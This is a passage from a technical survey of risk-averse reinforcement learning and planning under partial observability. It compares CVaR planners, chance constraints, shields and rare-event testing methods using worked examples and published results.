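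This also makes the estimates more reliable. Once the particles are fixed, their CVaR is a fixed number, so the only sampling error comes from averaging over future beliefs. Suppose a designer evaluates a policy three steps ahead at a level of 10% and wants 95% confidence that the estimate is too optimistic by at most three times the range of a single reward, which is a very loose requirement. The bound for iterated CVaR requires about 2.8 million sampled next beliefs at each step, while the bound for the current-state version requires 20.

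Neither figure includes the error from representing a belief with particles. Even in this setting, the theory requires at least 7,900 particles to bound that error with 95% confidence over a ten-step horizon, but the experiments used 200.

The current-state version is simpler, but it protects only against dangers that may already be present. It averages over everything that happens later, so it misses a danger that will become visible before it does harm. Suppose going fast earns 2 now, but with probability 0.01 it cracks a wheel, and the robot sees the crack on the next step and loses 52. The total is again 2 or −50. But the current reward is certain, and the robot knows the state by the time it loses the 52, so applying CVaR at each step changes nothing. Without discounting, the action scores 1.48 at every CVaR level, the same as for a risk-neutral agent, whereas iterated CVaR at 5% gives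 the correct value of −8.4.

### What caution cost the planners

Pariente and Indelman compared the ordinary, iterated and current-state versions of both planners in four tasks, with 500 episodes for each combination. Hitting an obstacle in Light-Dark cost 400 with probability 0.1, and in Push it cost 50 with probability 0.1. A step in a Laser Tag danger area earned 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 otherwise, for an average of zero. In a version of Pac-Man, colliding with a ghost cost 100 with probability 0.2. For POMCPOW, the mean return and the CVaR of the total return at 10% were:

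| Task | Risk-neutral: mean / CVaR | Iterated: mean / CVaR | Current-state: mean / CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Dark | −104.1 / −451.9 | −21.1 / −76.6 | −23.3 / −86.2 |
| Push | −12.2 / −44.9 | −12.5 / −33.1 | −13.9 / −22.4 |
| Laser Tag | −1.0 / −83.2 | −5.5 / −11.4 | −4.3 / −11.5 |
| Pac-Man | −9.6 / −67.6 | −6.3 / −41.6 | −14.5 / −45.5 |

In Light-Dark, caution raised the mean return. A perfect risk-neutral planner cannot have a lower mean return than a cautious one, so the risk-neutral planner in this test must have planned badly. One possible reason is that Pariente and Indelman tuned every planner's settings, including the risk-neutral one's, to the current-state CVaR score.

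In Push, the mean return barely changed, but the current-state planner reached the goal in only 33% of episodes, against 64% for the ordinary planner. The robot has to push the object close to an obstacle, and the current-state planner often took a detour or gave up. In Pac-Man, caution sometimes lowered the mean return without improving CVaR. With PFT-DPW, the current-state version reduced the mean return from −5.2 to −14.3, while CVaR stayed at about −43.

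In Pariente and Indelman's results, iterated POMCPOW has a better CVaR of total return than the current-state planners in three of the four environments, although the gap in Laser Tag is tiny. They write, however, that the current-state planners had the best CVaR in every environment. The current-state version was more consistent. It reduced dangerous encounters in all eight comparisons with an ordinary planner, while the iterated version did so in six. With PFT-DPW in Push, the iterated version collided more often than the ordinary planner and had a lower mean return.

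In Laser Tag, every state in a danger area has an average reward of zero, so a planner that computes CVaR over those averages would detect no danger. It can detect the danger only if each particle carries a randomly drawn reward. The test therefore measures protection against chance as well as against hidden state.

### Learning when the hidden states come out later

A learner has no model to simulate. Zhang and colleagues' entropic agent builds one by looking up the hidden states after each episode, which they call hindsight observation. A robot that trains in a simulator could do this, since the simulator records the true state. The agent repeats four steps:

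1. It estimates the probabilities of the model by counting how often each state, action and observation has occurred.
2. It works forward through every possible history, updating the reweighted belief that the entropic objective requires.
3. It works backward to find the best action for each history, adding a bonus for states and actions it has rarely encountered.
4. It plays one episode with the resulting policy, then looks up the hidden states and adds them to its counts.

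The bonus makes the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know, so it explores. Zhang and colleagues proved that the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

Without hindsight, the counts in the first step may be impossible to obtain. Suppose an agent that always goes slow sees a warning light once per episode, and the light comes on 26% of the time. This fits a world where danger has a probability of 10% and the light is right 80% of the time. It fits equally well a world where danger has a probability of 50% and the light comes on in 42% of dangerous episodes and 10% of calm ones. After a warning, the probability of danger is 31% in the first world and 81% in the second. More readings per episode could distinguish these two worlds, but in general observations may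 never reveal enough. Other researchers assume that observations do reveal enough, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantees become empty when this assumption fails.

The paper has no experiments. Its bound also handles catastrophes poorly, because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1. A designer can rescale rewards outside that range, but must then increase β to compensate. In the two-speed example, with β at 0.001, episodes of 100 steps and no termination penalty, risk aversion multiplies the number of episodes in the bound by about 1.2. A termination penalty of 100 widens the range of rewards from 2 to 100 and raises that factor to almost 5 million, however rarely the agent incurs it.

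### Predicting danger from recent history

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, do without both the model and the revealed states. Their agent sees only a window of recent observations and actions. For each available action, it predicts ρ, the risk of a safety violation in the near future. Several networks, known as critics, also estimate the action's return. The agent then:

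1. rules out actions whose predicted risk is above a fixed limit
2. scores each remaining action as (1 − ρ) · highest estimate + ρ · lowest estimate
3. takes the action with the best score, or the least risky action if none is below the limit
4. subtracts a multiple of ρ from the reward it receives, and trains the critics on the result.

Suppose the critics' estimates run from 90 to 120 for going fast and from 98 to 102 for going slow. Going slow carries no risk, so it scores 102. Going fast scores 117 if ρ is 0.1 and 96 if ρ is 0.8. The agent therefore switches to going slow when ρ exceeds 0.6, unless the limit rules out going fast at a lower ρ.

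The gap between the critics reflects how much they disagree, not how widely returns could vary. If they all agree, the second step has no effect, and only the limit and the penalty make the agent cautious. Neither can distinguish the known 1% hazard from the hidden one in the previous section, because both hazards carry the same risk on the next step.

Liu and colleagues bound the difference between an idealised version of their method and an agent that knows the full history and the true risk. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the error from the short window by 1/(1 − γ)² = 10,000 and the error in the predicted risk by 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A small loss of information can therefore make the guarantee very weak.

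The main test was insulin dosing in a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. The controller chose a dose every three minutes from glucose readings, without seeing meals directly. It trained for a month on each of ten virtual patients per age group and then ran for 14 days. Adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target glucose range and adolescents 71.6%, the best result for each group. These results improved on a planner that maintains a belief about the hidden state by 7.6% for adults and 14.7% for adolescents. Each decision took 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 61.9 for that planner.

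Two safe-learning baselines prevented dangerously low glucose in adults better than the method did, and the belief planner did so in adolescents, but all three left patients with high glucose for much longer. Liu and colleagues ranked the methods by their average rank on time in range, time too low and time too high. A doctor who considered low glucose more dangerous than high glucose might rank them differently.

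They also tested their agent on two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot problems. It balanced reward and safety cost better than ordinary reinforcement learning and several established safe-learning methods.

### Memory in place of a belief

A fixed window drops everything older than its length. A recurrent neural network can keep information for longer because it carries a list of numbers, its memory, from step to step. Like a Bayesian belief update, it computes the new memory from the old memory, the latest action and the latest observation. However, the network isn't given a model of the hidden states or how they behave. Training only favors keeping information that has helped it earn reward or predict returns.

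An agent that maximises static CVaR also needs its running total, so the network must either receive its rewards as inputs or infer them.

If the memory loses a warning, a risk measure can act on the wrong tail. Return to the two worlds from the previous section, where fast steps are safe with probability 0.8 and otherwise carry a hazard of 5%. Suppose a light at the start of the run shows which world the agent is in, and the agent then walks down a corridor for 20 steps before it can choose its speed. A network that remembers only ten steps has lost the signal by then. It learns one distribution of returns for both worlds, and the agent makes the same choice in each:

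- At a CVaR level of 50%, fast scores 133.4 and slow scores 100, so the agent goes fast. It does this even after a danger signal, when its mean return will be 33.6.
- At 30%, fast scores 89, so the agent goes slow. It does this even after an all-clear, when it could safely have earned 200 instead of 100.

In both cases, CVaR is correct for the distribution the network has learned, but that distribution mixes runs that the signal had separated. Lowering the CVaR level makes the agent more cautious everywhere but no better at recognising danger.

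Rare danger also makes the memory harder to train. Only runs in which a warning mattered can train the network to remember it, and there may be very few of them.

There seem to be few experiments that train recurrent agents on CVaR or a similar objective in POMDPs. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm stores a value for every history, Liu and colleagues' uses a fixed window, and the planners track particles. It is therefore still unclear how often trained recurrent agents make the mistake in the corridor example.

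### How large and how rare were the catastrophes?

| Method | What it assumes | Harm in the tests | How common the harm was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated CVaR planning | a model it can simulate | −30 for an obstacle, −5 for a danger area | not reported |
| Faster evaluation | an accurate and a cheap sensor model | fixed paths through danger areas | certain or likely on the dangerous path |
| Current-state CVaR planning | a model it can simulate | −50 to −400 | 10% to 20% on contact |
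| Entropic learning | hidden states revealed after each episode | no experiments | no experiments |
| Risk gating | safety labels, and danger that shows up soon | glucose out of range, safety costs | 18% of the time for adults, 28% for adolescents |

Many of these harms also do not end the episode. In the Light-Dark comparison with the 400-point penalty, the ordinary planners hit obstacles more than twice per episode on average. These collisions reduced the agents' return but did not stop them from earning later rewards.

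The largest penalty, 400, had a 10% probability on contact, the same as the CVaR level, so about 20 of a planner's 200 particles would typically incur it in a single simulated collision. If the probability were one in 1,000, no particle would incur it in 82% of simulated collisions, and the planner would then treat the obstacle as harmless.

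## Does capping the probability of catastrophe work better than pricing it?

In theory, a cap and a price can lead to the same expected return, so the choice depends mostly on which number the designer can justify and how reliably an agent can respect it. Pricing, through penalties or risk measures, lowers the score of a risky policy but leaves it available. A cap rules out every policy whose chance of termination exceeds a limit, and the agent maximises expected return among the rest.

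### Two kinds of limit

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. A constrained POMDP is the same problem with a hidden state. A chance constraint instead limits the probability that a bad event ever happens during an episode:

Pr(bad event) ≤ Δ

Lu and Yi (2026) argue in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that limits on expected cost can miss rare disasters. A policy with a total cost of 1 in every run has the same expected cost as one with a total cost of 100 in one run out of 100 and 0 in the rest. A rule that the total cost may exceed 10 in at most 0.5% of runs rejects only the second policy.

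For termination, a limit on expected cost can be the same as a limit on probability. A run ends only once, so if termination has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, the expected cost equals the probability of termination. Many constrained methods discount costs, which gives later terminations less weight.

### How a limit becomes a price

The standard way to train an agent under a limit is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is never negative, and maximise:

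expected return − λ · (chance of termination − Δ)

While λ stays fixed, λΔ is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary problem with a penalty of λ for termination. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (chance of termination − Δ))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare. The designer chooses the limit, and training finds the price.

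*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual condition under which the two problems have the same best value. This is the Slater condition, which requires some policy to keep its cost strictly below the limit. The paper's upper bound on the price is inversely proportional to that policy's margin, so the price may have to be very high if even the safest policy is only just below the limit.

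### A 10% limit on a hidden hazard

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is capped at 10% in the hidden-hazard version of the two-speed example, with γ at 0.99. Each fast step carries a hazard of 0.05 in the dangerous world, which has probability 0.2, and no hazard otherwise. If an agent takes n fast steps and then stays slow, its run ends in catastrophe with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). This is 9.7% for 13 fast steps and 10.2% for 14, so the cap allows at most 13 fast steps.

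| Policy | Chance of termination | Chance in the dangerous world | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 2 fast steps, then slow | 2% | 10% | 100.1 |
| 13 fast steps, then slow | 9.7% | 49% | 102.5 |
| Toss a coin: always fast or always slow | 10% | 50% | 133.4 |
| Always fast | 20% | 100% | 166.7 |

The 13 fast steps use almost all of the allowed termination risk but add only 2.5 points. Surviving a fast step is evidence of safety, so the risk per fast step falls from 1% on the first to 0.57% on the fourteenth. The agent therefore goes fast while the risk is highest and stops as it falls. The agent does much better if it tosses a coin at the start and then goes fast either always or never. Half of its runs then have a 20% chance of termination and the rest have none, so the overall chance is 10%, which is exactly the limit.

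No price alone makes the agent choose this policy. Without discounting, always going fast and always going slow are equally good when the price of termination is about 334 points. At any lower price the agent always goes fast and breaks the limit, and at any higher price it never goes fast. At the break-even price, it has no reason to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin. The limit and the price give the same best value, but the agent needs both to choose the right mixture.

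### On average, or in each possible world?

The coin toss and the 13-step plan both satisfy the limit on average, but about half of the runs in the dangerous world end in catastrophe under either one. If the 10% limit applied to each world separately, a plan without a coin toss could take only two fast steps.

The right version of the limit depends partly on who bears the risk, as with the spread of returns. A limit on average risk may suit the owner of a fleet of robots, but it would permit a treatment that seriously harms half of all patients with an undiagnosed allergy, because most patients have no allergy.

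An average limit also depends on the prior. If the true probability of danger is 0.4, the 13-step plan ends in catastrophe in 19.5% of runs. A separate limit for each world doesn't depend on that probability, but the designer has to list the right worlds, and a very unlikely world can determine the policy.

A compromise is to require the limit to hold with a stated confidence. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that are still learning the transition probabilities. They warn that an agent that looks only at expected risk may favour an action whose risk it knows little about. Their agent estimates the mean and variance of its belief about the risk, then uses Cantelli's inequality to bound the chance that the true risk is at least k above the mean:

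variance / (variance + k²)

For the first fast step in the example, the mean risk is 1% and the standard deviation is 2%. The inequality gives at least 69% confidence that the risk is below 4%, although the exact figure is 80%. If the risk were known to be 1%, it would be below 4% with certainty. Since the dangerous world has probability 0.2, requiring 95% confidence in this example means enforcing the limit in both worlds.

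### Carrying the allowance forward

An agent under a limit has to keep track of how much risk it has already used. If the next step ends the run with probability p, and the rest of the plan does so with probability p′ given survival, the total is p + (1 − p)p′. The allowance for the rest of the plan is therefore:

new Δ = (Δ − p) / (1 − p)

The 10% allowance falls to 9.1% after one fast step and to 0.3% after 13, less than the 0.57% that another fast step would use.

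An agent that ignores the risk it has already taken and plans afresh with a 10% limit will always allow at least 13 more fast steps, because its belief in danger never rises above 20%. If it replans after every step, it never reaches the slow part of its plan, and its chance of termination is 20%. The opposite mistake is to add up the risk correctly but ignore the evidence from surviving each step. An agent that counted a 1% risk for every fast step would estimate the risk of 13 steps at 12.2% and stop after 10.

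Observations make it harder to track how much of the allowed probability of failure a plan uses, because the plan can take more risk after one observation than after another. Ayton and Williams (2018) note in *Vulcan* that the best action in a state therefore depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, including branches that the agent may never reach.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how a cap on expected cost can go wrong, using the example of a rover in a cave. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and crossing rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. Tunnel B is clear but gives a lower reward. The limit on expected cost is 5. As the rover heads for tunnel A, it receives an observation that is right 80% of the time. A warning of rocks raises the expected cost of entering to 8, and an all-clear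 lowers it to 2. These average 5, which meets the limit, so the best plan at the start is to enter tunnel A whatever the observation, for a return of 12. Half the time, the rover is warned of rocks and enters anyway, at an expected cost above the limit, although it could still take tunnel B.

Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It is a fault only if the owner wants the limit to hold for each rover, given the information that rover has.

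Their remedy is to carry an allowance d along every history and require the expected future cost to stay within it:

new d = (d − expected cost of this step) / γ

In the cave, the rover can no longer enter tunnel A after a warning, so the best plan is to choose tunnel B at the start, for a return of 10. Ho and colleagues proved that this version always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, provided that some policy satisfies the limits. This version also rules out the coin toss in the hidden-hazard example, because an agent that has started going fast and plans to continue has a future risk well above its allowance.

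The paper compares its planner, ARCS, with CGCP, an existing planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at each step. A violation is a run in which the allowance falls below zero.

| Problem | CGCP: return / violations | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 / 51% | 6.12 / 0% | 10.00 / 0% |
| Tiger with a cost limit | −1.69 / 75% | −2.98 / 14% | −5.75 / 0% |
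| Larger cave | 1.61 / 50% | 1.22 / 31% | 1.03 / 0% |
| Rock collecting, small | 10.43 / 51% | 1.68 / 78% | 6.52 / 0% |
| Rock collecting, medium | 11.98 / 41% | 9.64 / 18% | 11.77 / 0% |
| Rock collecting, large | 10.78 / 36% | 11.17 / 20% | 6.61 / 0% |

Replanning doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the simplified cave, the rover sets off for tunnel A, changes its plan after a warning, and ends up with a lower return than if it had chosen tunnel B at once. ARCS had no violations but often had lower returns, which may be partly due to its slower search. With the limit set too high to have any effect, it reached a return of only 14.9 on the medium rock problem in five minutes, while an ordinary POMDP planner reached 23.9.

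### Planning under a chance constraint

In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) developed a planner that searches forward through the beliefs the agent could reach. It computes a lower bound on the risk of each branch and discards the branch if that bound exceeds the limit, so it never discards a plan that meets the limit. They demonstrated it on restoring power after a fault and on planning for autonomous science agents. *RAO* covers only finite horizons and deterministic policies, as *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) also points out. In the hidden-hazard example, ruling out randomisation lowers the best return from 133.4 to 102.5.

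For larger problems, *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the expected return, the best action and the probability of failure from a belief. The planner uses these estimates to guide a tree search and considers only actions whose estimated failure probability is within a threshold. If the search keeps finding riskier actions, the threshold rises, so at least one action always qualifies.

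The planner ran 100 times on each of three problems, where failure meant stopping in the wrong place (in a version of Light-Dark), a mid-air collision, or a leak from underground carbon dioxide storage. The target failure rates were 1%, 1% and 5%, in that order, and the observed rates were 1%, 0% and 5%, though 100 runs can't reliably distinguish 1% from 3%. With a fixed threshold, the rates were 66%, 3% and 69%. One possible reason is that when no action meets a fixed threshold, every action scores zero, so the search stops favoring the less risky ones.

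Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero directly with BetaZero, the planner they had extended, which subtracts a penalty for failure. They tried penalties from 10 to 1,000 on Light-Dark, and ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and safety than BetaZero did at any of them. This result is useful for choosing between the two programs, but it doesn't show that capping the probability of failure is better in principle. With perfect planning, no policy could beat the combinations available from the full range of penalties and mixtures of the resulting policies, so the gap must come from how well each program learned and searched.

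### Shields

A shield caps the probability of catastrophe at zero by blocking unsafe actions. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields that track which states are possible but not how probable each one is. The shield blocks any action that could leave the agent unable to guarantee that it will stay safe and reach its goal. The designer must know which transitions are possible but does not need to know their probabilities.

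In six simulated tasks, an unshielded agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and a shielded agent never did. Shielded agents also often learned faster, because they didn't waste episodes on crashes. When Carr and colleagues removed the shield gradually during training, agents averaged 27 violations, compared with 1,867 when they removed it suddenly.

To provide this guarantee, the shield must treat a one-in-a-million danger the same as a likely one. In the hidden-hazard example, it would never allow a fast step, because slow steps never rule out the dangerous world.

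In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) found that such shields can be too conservative to use. They estimate a range of possible sensor error rates from labelled data, and their shield allows an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief consistent with that range and the observations. The shield improved safety over existing methods in four case studies, including aircraft taxiing. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster, sampling-based version lacks that guarantee.

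A threshold on each action also differs from a limit on risk over the whole run. If the hidden-hazard agent can go fast whenever the world is at least 75% likely to be safe, it does so from the first step, when that probability is 80%. The probability rises with every step it survives, so it keeps going fast and has a 20% chance of termination over the run. If the threshold is 85%, the agent never goes fast, because the initial 80% is too low.

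Tracking possible states also scales poorly, because 20 states already have about a million subsets. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this by assembling a shield from smaller ones.

### Arguments for a price

With a limit on the probability of catastrophe, the designer doesn't have to set a price for it. Moss and colleagues note that industries such as aviation and finance often state their requirements as a target failure probability. A limit also keeps its meaning when the rewards change. If every reward in the hidden-hazard example doubles, the break-even price doubles to 667, but a 10% limit doesn't need to change.

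However, a limit can allow risk where it adds little return. Suppose a company runs two robots in that example, and the second earns ten times as much per step. Under a 10% limit each, both toss a coin to choose between going slow and going fast, and their expected returns add up to 1,467. With a penalty of 1,000 per termination, the first always goes slow and the second always goes fast. The expected number of terminations is still 0.2, but the total expected return before penalties is 1,767. A shared limit across both robots would achieve the same result but would require planning for them together.

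Pariente and Indelman object that a chance constraint needs a yes-or-no definition of danger and, unlike CVaR, ignores severity. A robot that breaks down counts the same as one that falls on a bystander, because both have ended their runs. A designer can set a separate limit for each kind of failure, but then has to choose a number for each. In their work on faster evaluation, Pariente and Indelman call the two approaches complementary, since chance constraints keep an agent out of certain states and CVaR guards against poor returns. CVaR is the better fit for a trader worried about losses, since no particular set of market prices counts as failure.

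A limit may also be impossible to meet. If a robot on a cracking floor can choose only between a 12% and a 60% chance of termination, a 10% limit rules out both, while a penalty for termination still ranks them. The usual solution, which ARCS uses, is to take the least risky action when none meets the limit, but the agent may then give up a lot of return to reduce the risk from 12% to 11.9%. ConstrainedZero raises the limit instead, so the agent aims for the original limit but may exceed it.

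### Limits that fail during training

An untrained agent can't learn where the danger is from a limit or a price alone. Zaccaria and colleagues' algorithm starts with a price of zero, so the agent initially learns as if there were no limit. In the hidden-hazard example, an agent that always adopted the best policy for the current price would go fast until the price rose above 334, go slow until it fell back below 334, and then repeat the cycle. Its chance of termination could average 10% over training, even though each policy it used had a chance of either 20% or zero.

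Zaccaria and colleagues update the policy more gradually, but their guarantee is also an average over training, so safe policies can offset unsafe ones. They state that it doesn't cover individual iterations or the final policy. In their gridworld test, the average violation approached zero, and longer histories helped. The unsafe cells carried a cost but didn't end the run.

Their theory also assumes that old information steadily loses its influence on the belief. This assumption fails in the hidden-hazard example, where the world never changes and slow steps reveal nothing. An agent that saw only its last few actions also couldn't tell whether it had taken 11 fast steps or 13.

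A learner can avoid real violations by training in a simulator and accepting only policies that it can show to be safe. Lu and Yi do this for fully observed problems by adding the remaining cost allowance to the state and calculating a pessimistic estimate of the chance of exceeding it. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns none. They prove that the data needed to certify a policy grows with the inverse square of the margin between that chance and its limit. Under a limit of 0.1%, the margin can't exceed 0.1%, and certifying a policy with that margin takes about 100 times as much data as one with a margin of 1%.

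## How can an agent or its testers learn about an event that almost never happens?

Waiting for the event to happen is usually too slow, and the event may be fatal to the agent. Agents and testers therefore have to rely on related evidence, such as the failures of weaker agents or advice from someone who already knows the danger.

If a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode, 10,000 episodes have a 37% chance of containing none. After n episodes without a catastrophe, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, since a higher rate would have produced at least one catastrophe more than 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe. Observing one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes also leaves the rate uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1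 in 1,800.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that learns from its own survival. In the two-speed example with γ at 0.99, going fast is worthwhile if the hazard is below 1%. To be 95% confident of that, the agent must survive about 300 fast steps. If the hazard is 1%, 95% of the agents that try will terminate before they reach 300 steps. At γ = 0.999, the agent would have to survive about 3,000 steps, because an agent with more future reward to lose needs a longer test.

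A more cautious objective doesn't help if the data contain no catastrophe. If an agent plays the earlier gamble 100 times and never sees the −50, its estimate of CVaR is 2 at every level. CVaR's worst-case reweighting can't correct this, because an outcome with an estimated probability of zero still has a probability of zero after reweighting.

### Testing where failure is likely

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a carmaker that thinks one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. Under the 3/n rule, it would need about 300 million crash-free test miles to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

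Importance sampling can reduce the number of test episodes needed. The tester runs more tests in conditions where failure is likely, then weights each result to correct for the extra tests. Suppose a robot starts on ice in 1% of episodes and falls in 1% of those, but never falls otherwise. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the tester starts half of the episodes on ice, the robot falls about once in 200 episodes. Icy starts are now 50 times as common as before, so each fall counts as 1/50 of a failure, and the estimate is still 1 in 10,000 on average. In 10,000 episodes, the tester can expect 50 falls instead of one.

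The method also works for hidden dangers, because a tester with a simulator can set a state that the agent can't see. In the hidden-hazard example, the tester could start every run in the dangerous world and multiply the observed termination rate by 0.2, the probability of that world. Any error in this probability carries over to the estimate. If the true probability is 0.4, the estimate will be half the true rate.

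Usually the tester doesn't know in advance which conditions are dangerous. One of Uesato and colleagues' agents, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell only about once in 110,000 episodes after training on 300,000. That was too rarely to learn much from its own falls. But earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, and the training data already included those falls. Uesato and colleagues used them to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To estimate the final agent's failure rate, the tester then:

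1. draws a starting condition at random, with the usual frequencies
2. keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and otherwise draws again
3. runs the agent and records whether it fails
4. divides each failure by the probability used in the second step, averages the results over all runs, and multiplies by the average of that probability across ordinary starting conditions.

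If the predictions are perfect, weighting tests by the square root of the predicted failure probability gives the most precise estimate for a given number of runs. A condition in which the agent fails 100 times as often as in another then gets ten times as many tests, relative to how often each condition occurs. Inaccurate predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as they are above zero wherever the agent can fail.

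Finding a single failure is easier. The tester draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues compared both uses with random testing on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car:

| Task | Episodes to find one failure: random / guided | Episodes to estimate the rate: random / guided |
|---|---|---|
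| Driving | 1,000 / 5 | 11,000 / 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 / 33 | 510,000 / 15,000 |

In the first comparison, the median savings across five agents were factors of 198 and 3,100. In the second, which counted the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, the savings were factors of 14 and 34. Estimation gains less because the tester has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

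Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. Among 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had no recorded failure after 500,000 test episodes, so the tester could only pick one of those 36 at random. Guided testing picked a version that was over three times as reliable as the random pick.

These savings depend on weaker agents failing in the same kinds of situation as the final agent. If the final agent has a new weakness, the network may predict almost no risk in the situations that expose it, and the tester will rarely try them. The estimate is still unbiased, because a few very high estimates balance many that are too low, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably get one that is too low. Uesato and colleagues reduced this problem on the humanoid with a network that predicts more risk for unfamiliar starting conditions.

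### Extrapolating from ordinary bad luck

Importance sampling needs some idea of which conditions lead to disaster. Without it, an agent can try to infer the size of extreme losses from the pattern of moderate ones. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, do this with a theorem from extreme-value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the losses beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. Each curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which sets how quickly very large losses become rare. For returns, with a threshold u, the resulting estimate is:

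CVaR ≈ u − σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

where s is the share of runs that return less than u, divided by the CVaR level. The formula requires ξ to be below 1, since otherwise the average loss in the tail is infinite, and it has a slightly different form when ξ is zero.

Suppose an agent has 2,000 sample runs and must estimate the average return of the worst 0.2%. Averaging them directly would use only four runs. If 5% of runs return less than −10, the agent can instead fit the curve to 100 runs. With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.4, s is 25 and CVaR is about −73. With ξ = 0.6, CVaR is about −145, so a modest error in ξ can double the predicted loss.

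To train a policy, the algorithm slightly changes each of the policy's parameters, simulates again with the same random numbers, and moves the parameters in the direction that improves the estimate. Davar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with one parameter and a known best answer, using 2,000 runs per update and a level of 0.2%. It approached the best policy faster than plain averaging for all three shapes of the loss distribution, and its advantage grew as extreme losses became more common. However, the problem favoured the method because the losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly.

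Extrapolation works best when a disaster is a larger version of an ordinary loss, as it may be for a trader. Many terminations are a different kind of event. In the gamble, the only outcomes are 2 and −50, so a sample without a −50 has no smaller losses to extrapolate from. Similarly, data from a robot's slow trips may not help estimate the chance that its wheel will snap.

### Planning for the worst plausible probability

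An agent with no recorded catastrophe can still ask how high the probability could be, given how little it has seen. A credal set contains every probability distribution that is plausible given the data. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give a driving agent one such set for each cell of a map. The set includes every crash probability that explains the record at least 15% as well as the best-fitting value does. After k visits without a crash, the best-fitting value is zero, and the set contains every p for which:

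(1 − p)^k ≥ 0.15

The highest plausible crash probability is therefore 85% after one visit, 21% after eight and 9% after 20. A cut-off of 5% instead of 15% would give the tester's bound of about 3/n.

In the larger of two experiments, a belt of hazardous cells lies between the car and its goal. The reward is −1 for each step, 300 for reaching the goal, and −40 for a crash, which ends the episode. The direct route takes 91 steps and crosses twelve hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 1.2%, so 13.5% of trips end in a crash. The mean return on this route is 169.4. A safe detour takes 136 steps and always returns 164.

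Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that plan from a fixed set of data. One maximises expected return using the observed crash frequencies. Another uses the same frequencies but maximises CVaR at 10%. The credal agent also uses CVaR at 10%, but for the least favourable probabilities in its sets. Their choices depended on how often the data covered each hazard cell:

| Observations per hazard cell | Expected return | CVaR with observed frequencies | CVaR with credal sets |
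|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 67 | shortcut | shortcut | detour |
| 90 | shortcut | shortcut in 73% of trials | detour |
| 167 to 400 | shortcut | detour | detour |

The risk-neutral agent's choice is right by its own standard, since the shortcut has the higher mean return. The agent with ordinary CVaR should prefer the detour, but it took the shortcut until it had enough data, probably in part because it could steer through cells with no recorded crash. A hazard cell has a 45% chance of showing no crashes in 67 observations, compared with 13% in 167. By choosing the cells that look safest, the agent therefore selects those where the data most understate the risk.

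The credal agent never crashed, but its caution would lower its return if the belt were safe, because the shortcut would then return 209. By a rough calculation, the agent would still take the detour until it had about 1,000 crash-free observations of every hazard cell. It also needs plenty of data about the detour, which looked acceptable only because 10,000 observations of each ordinary cell kept its worst-case crash probability at 2.5%.

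A simulated hospital task tested the same idea with a danger that was rare or missing in the training data. Some septic patients had an unusual presentation, and sending a septic patient home was the worst possible error. A method that trained on CVaR avoided this error as long as the data included some of these patients. When the data included none, it did as badly as an ordinary predictor, while the credal method's CVaR barely changed. In the main version, where the data included about six such patients, the credal method had a better CVaR than the ordinary predictor (−6.7 versus −10.2) but a lower mean return (−1.97 versus −1.63).

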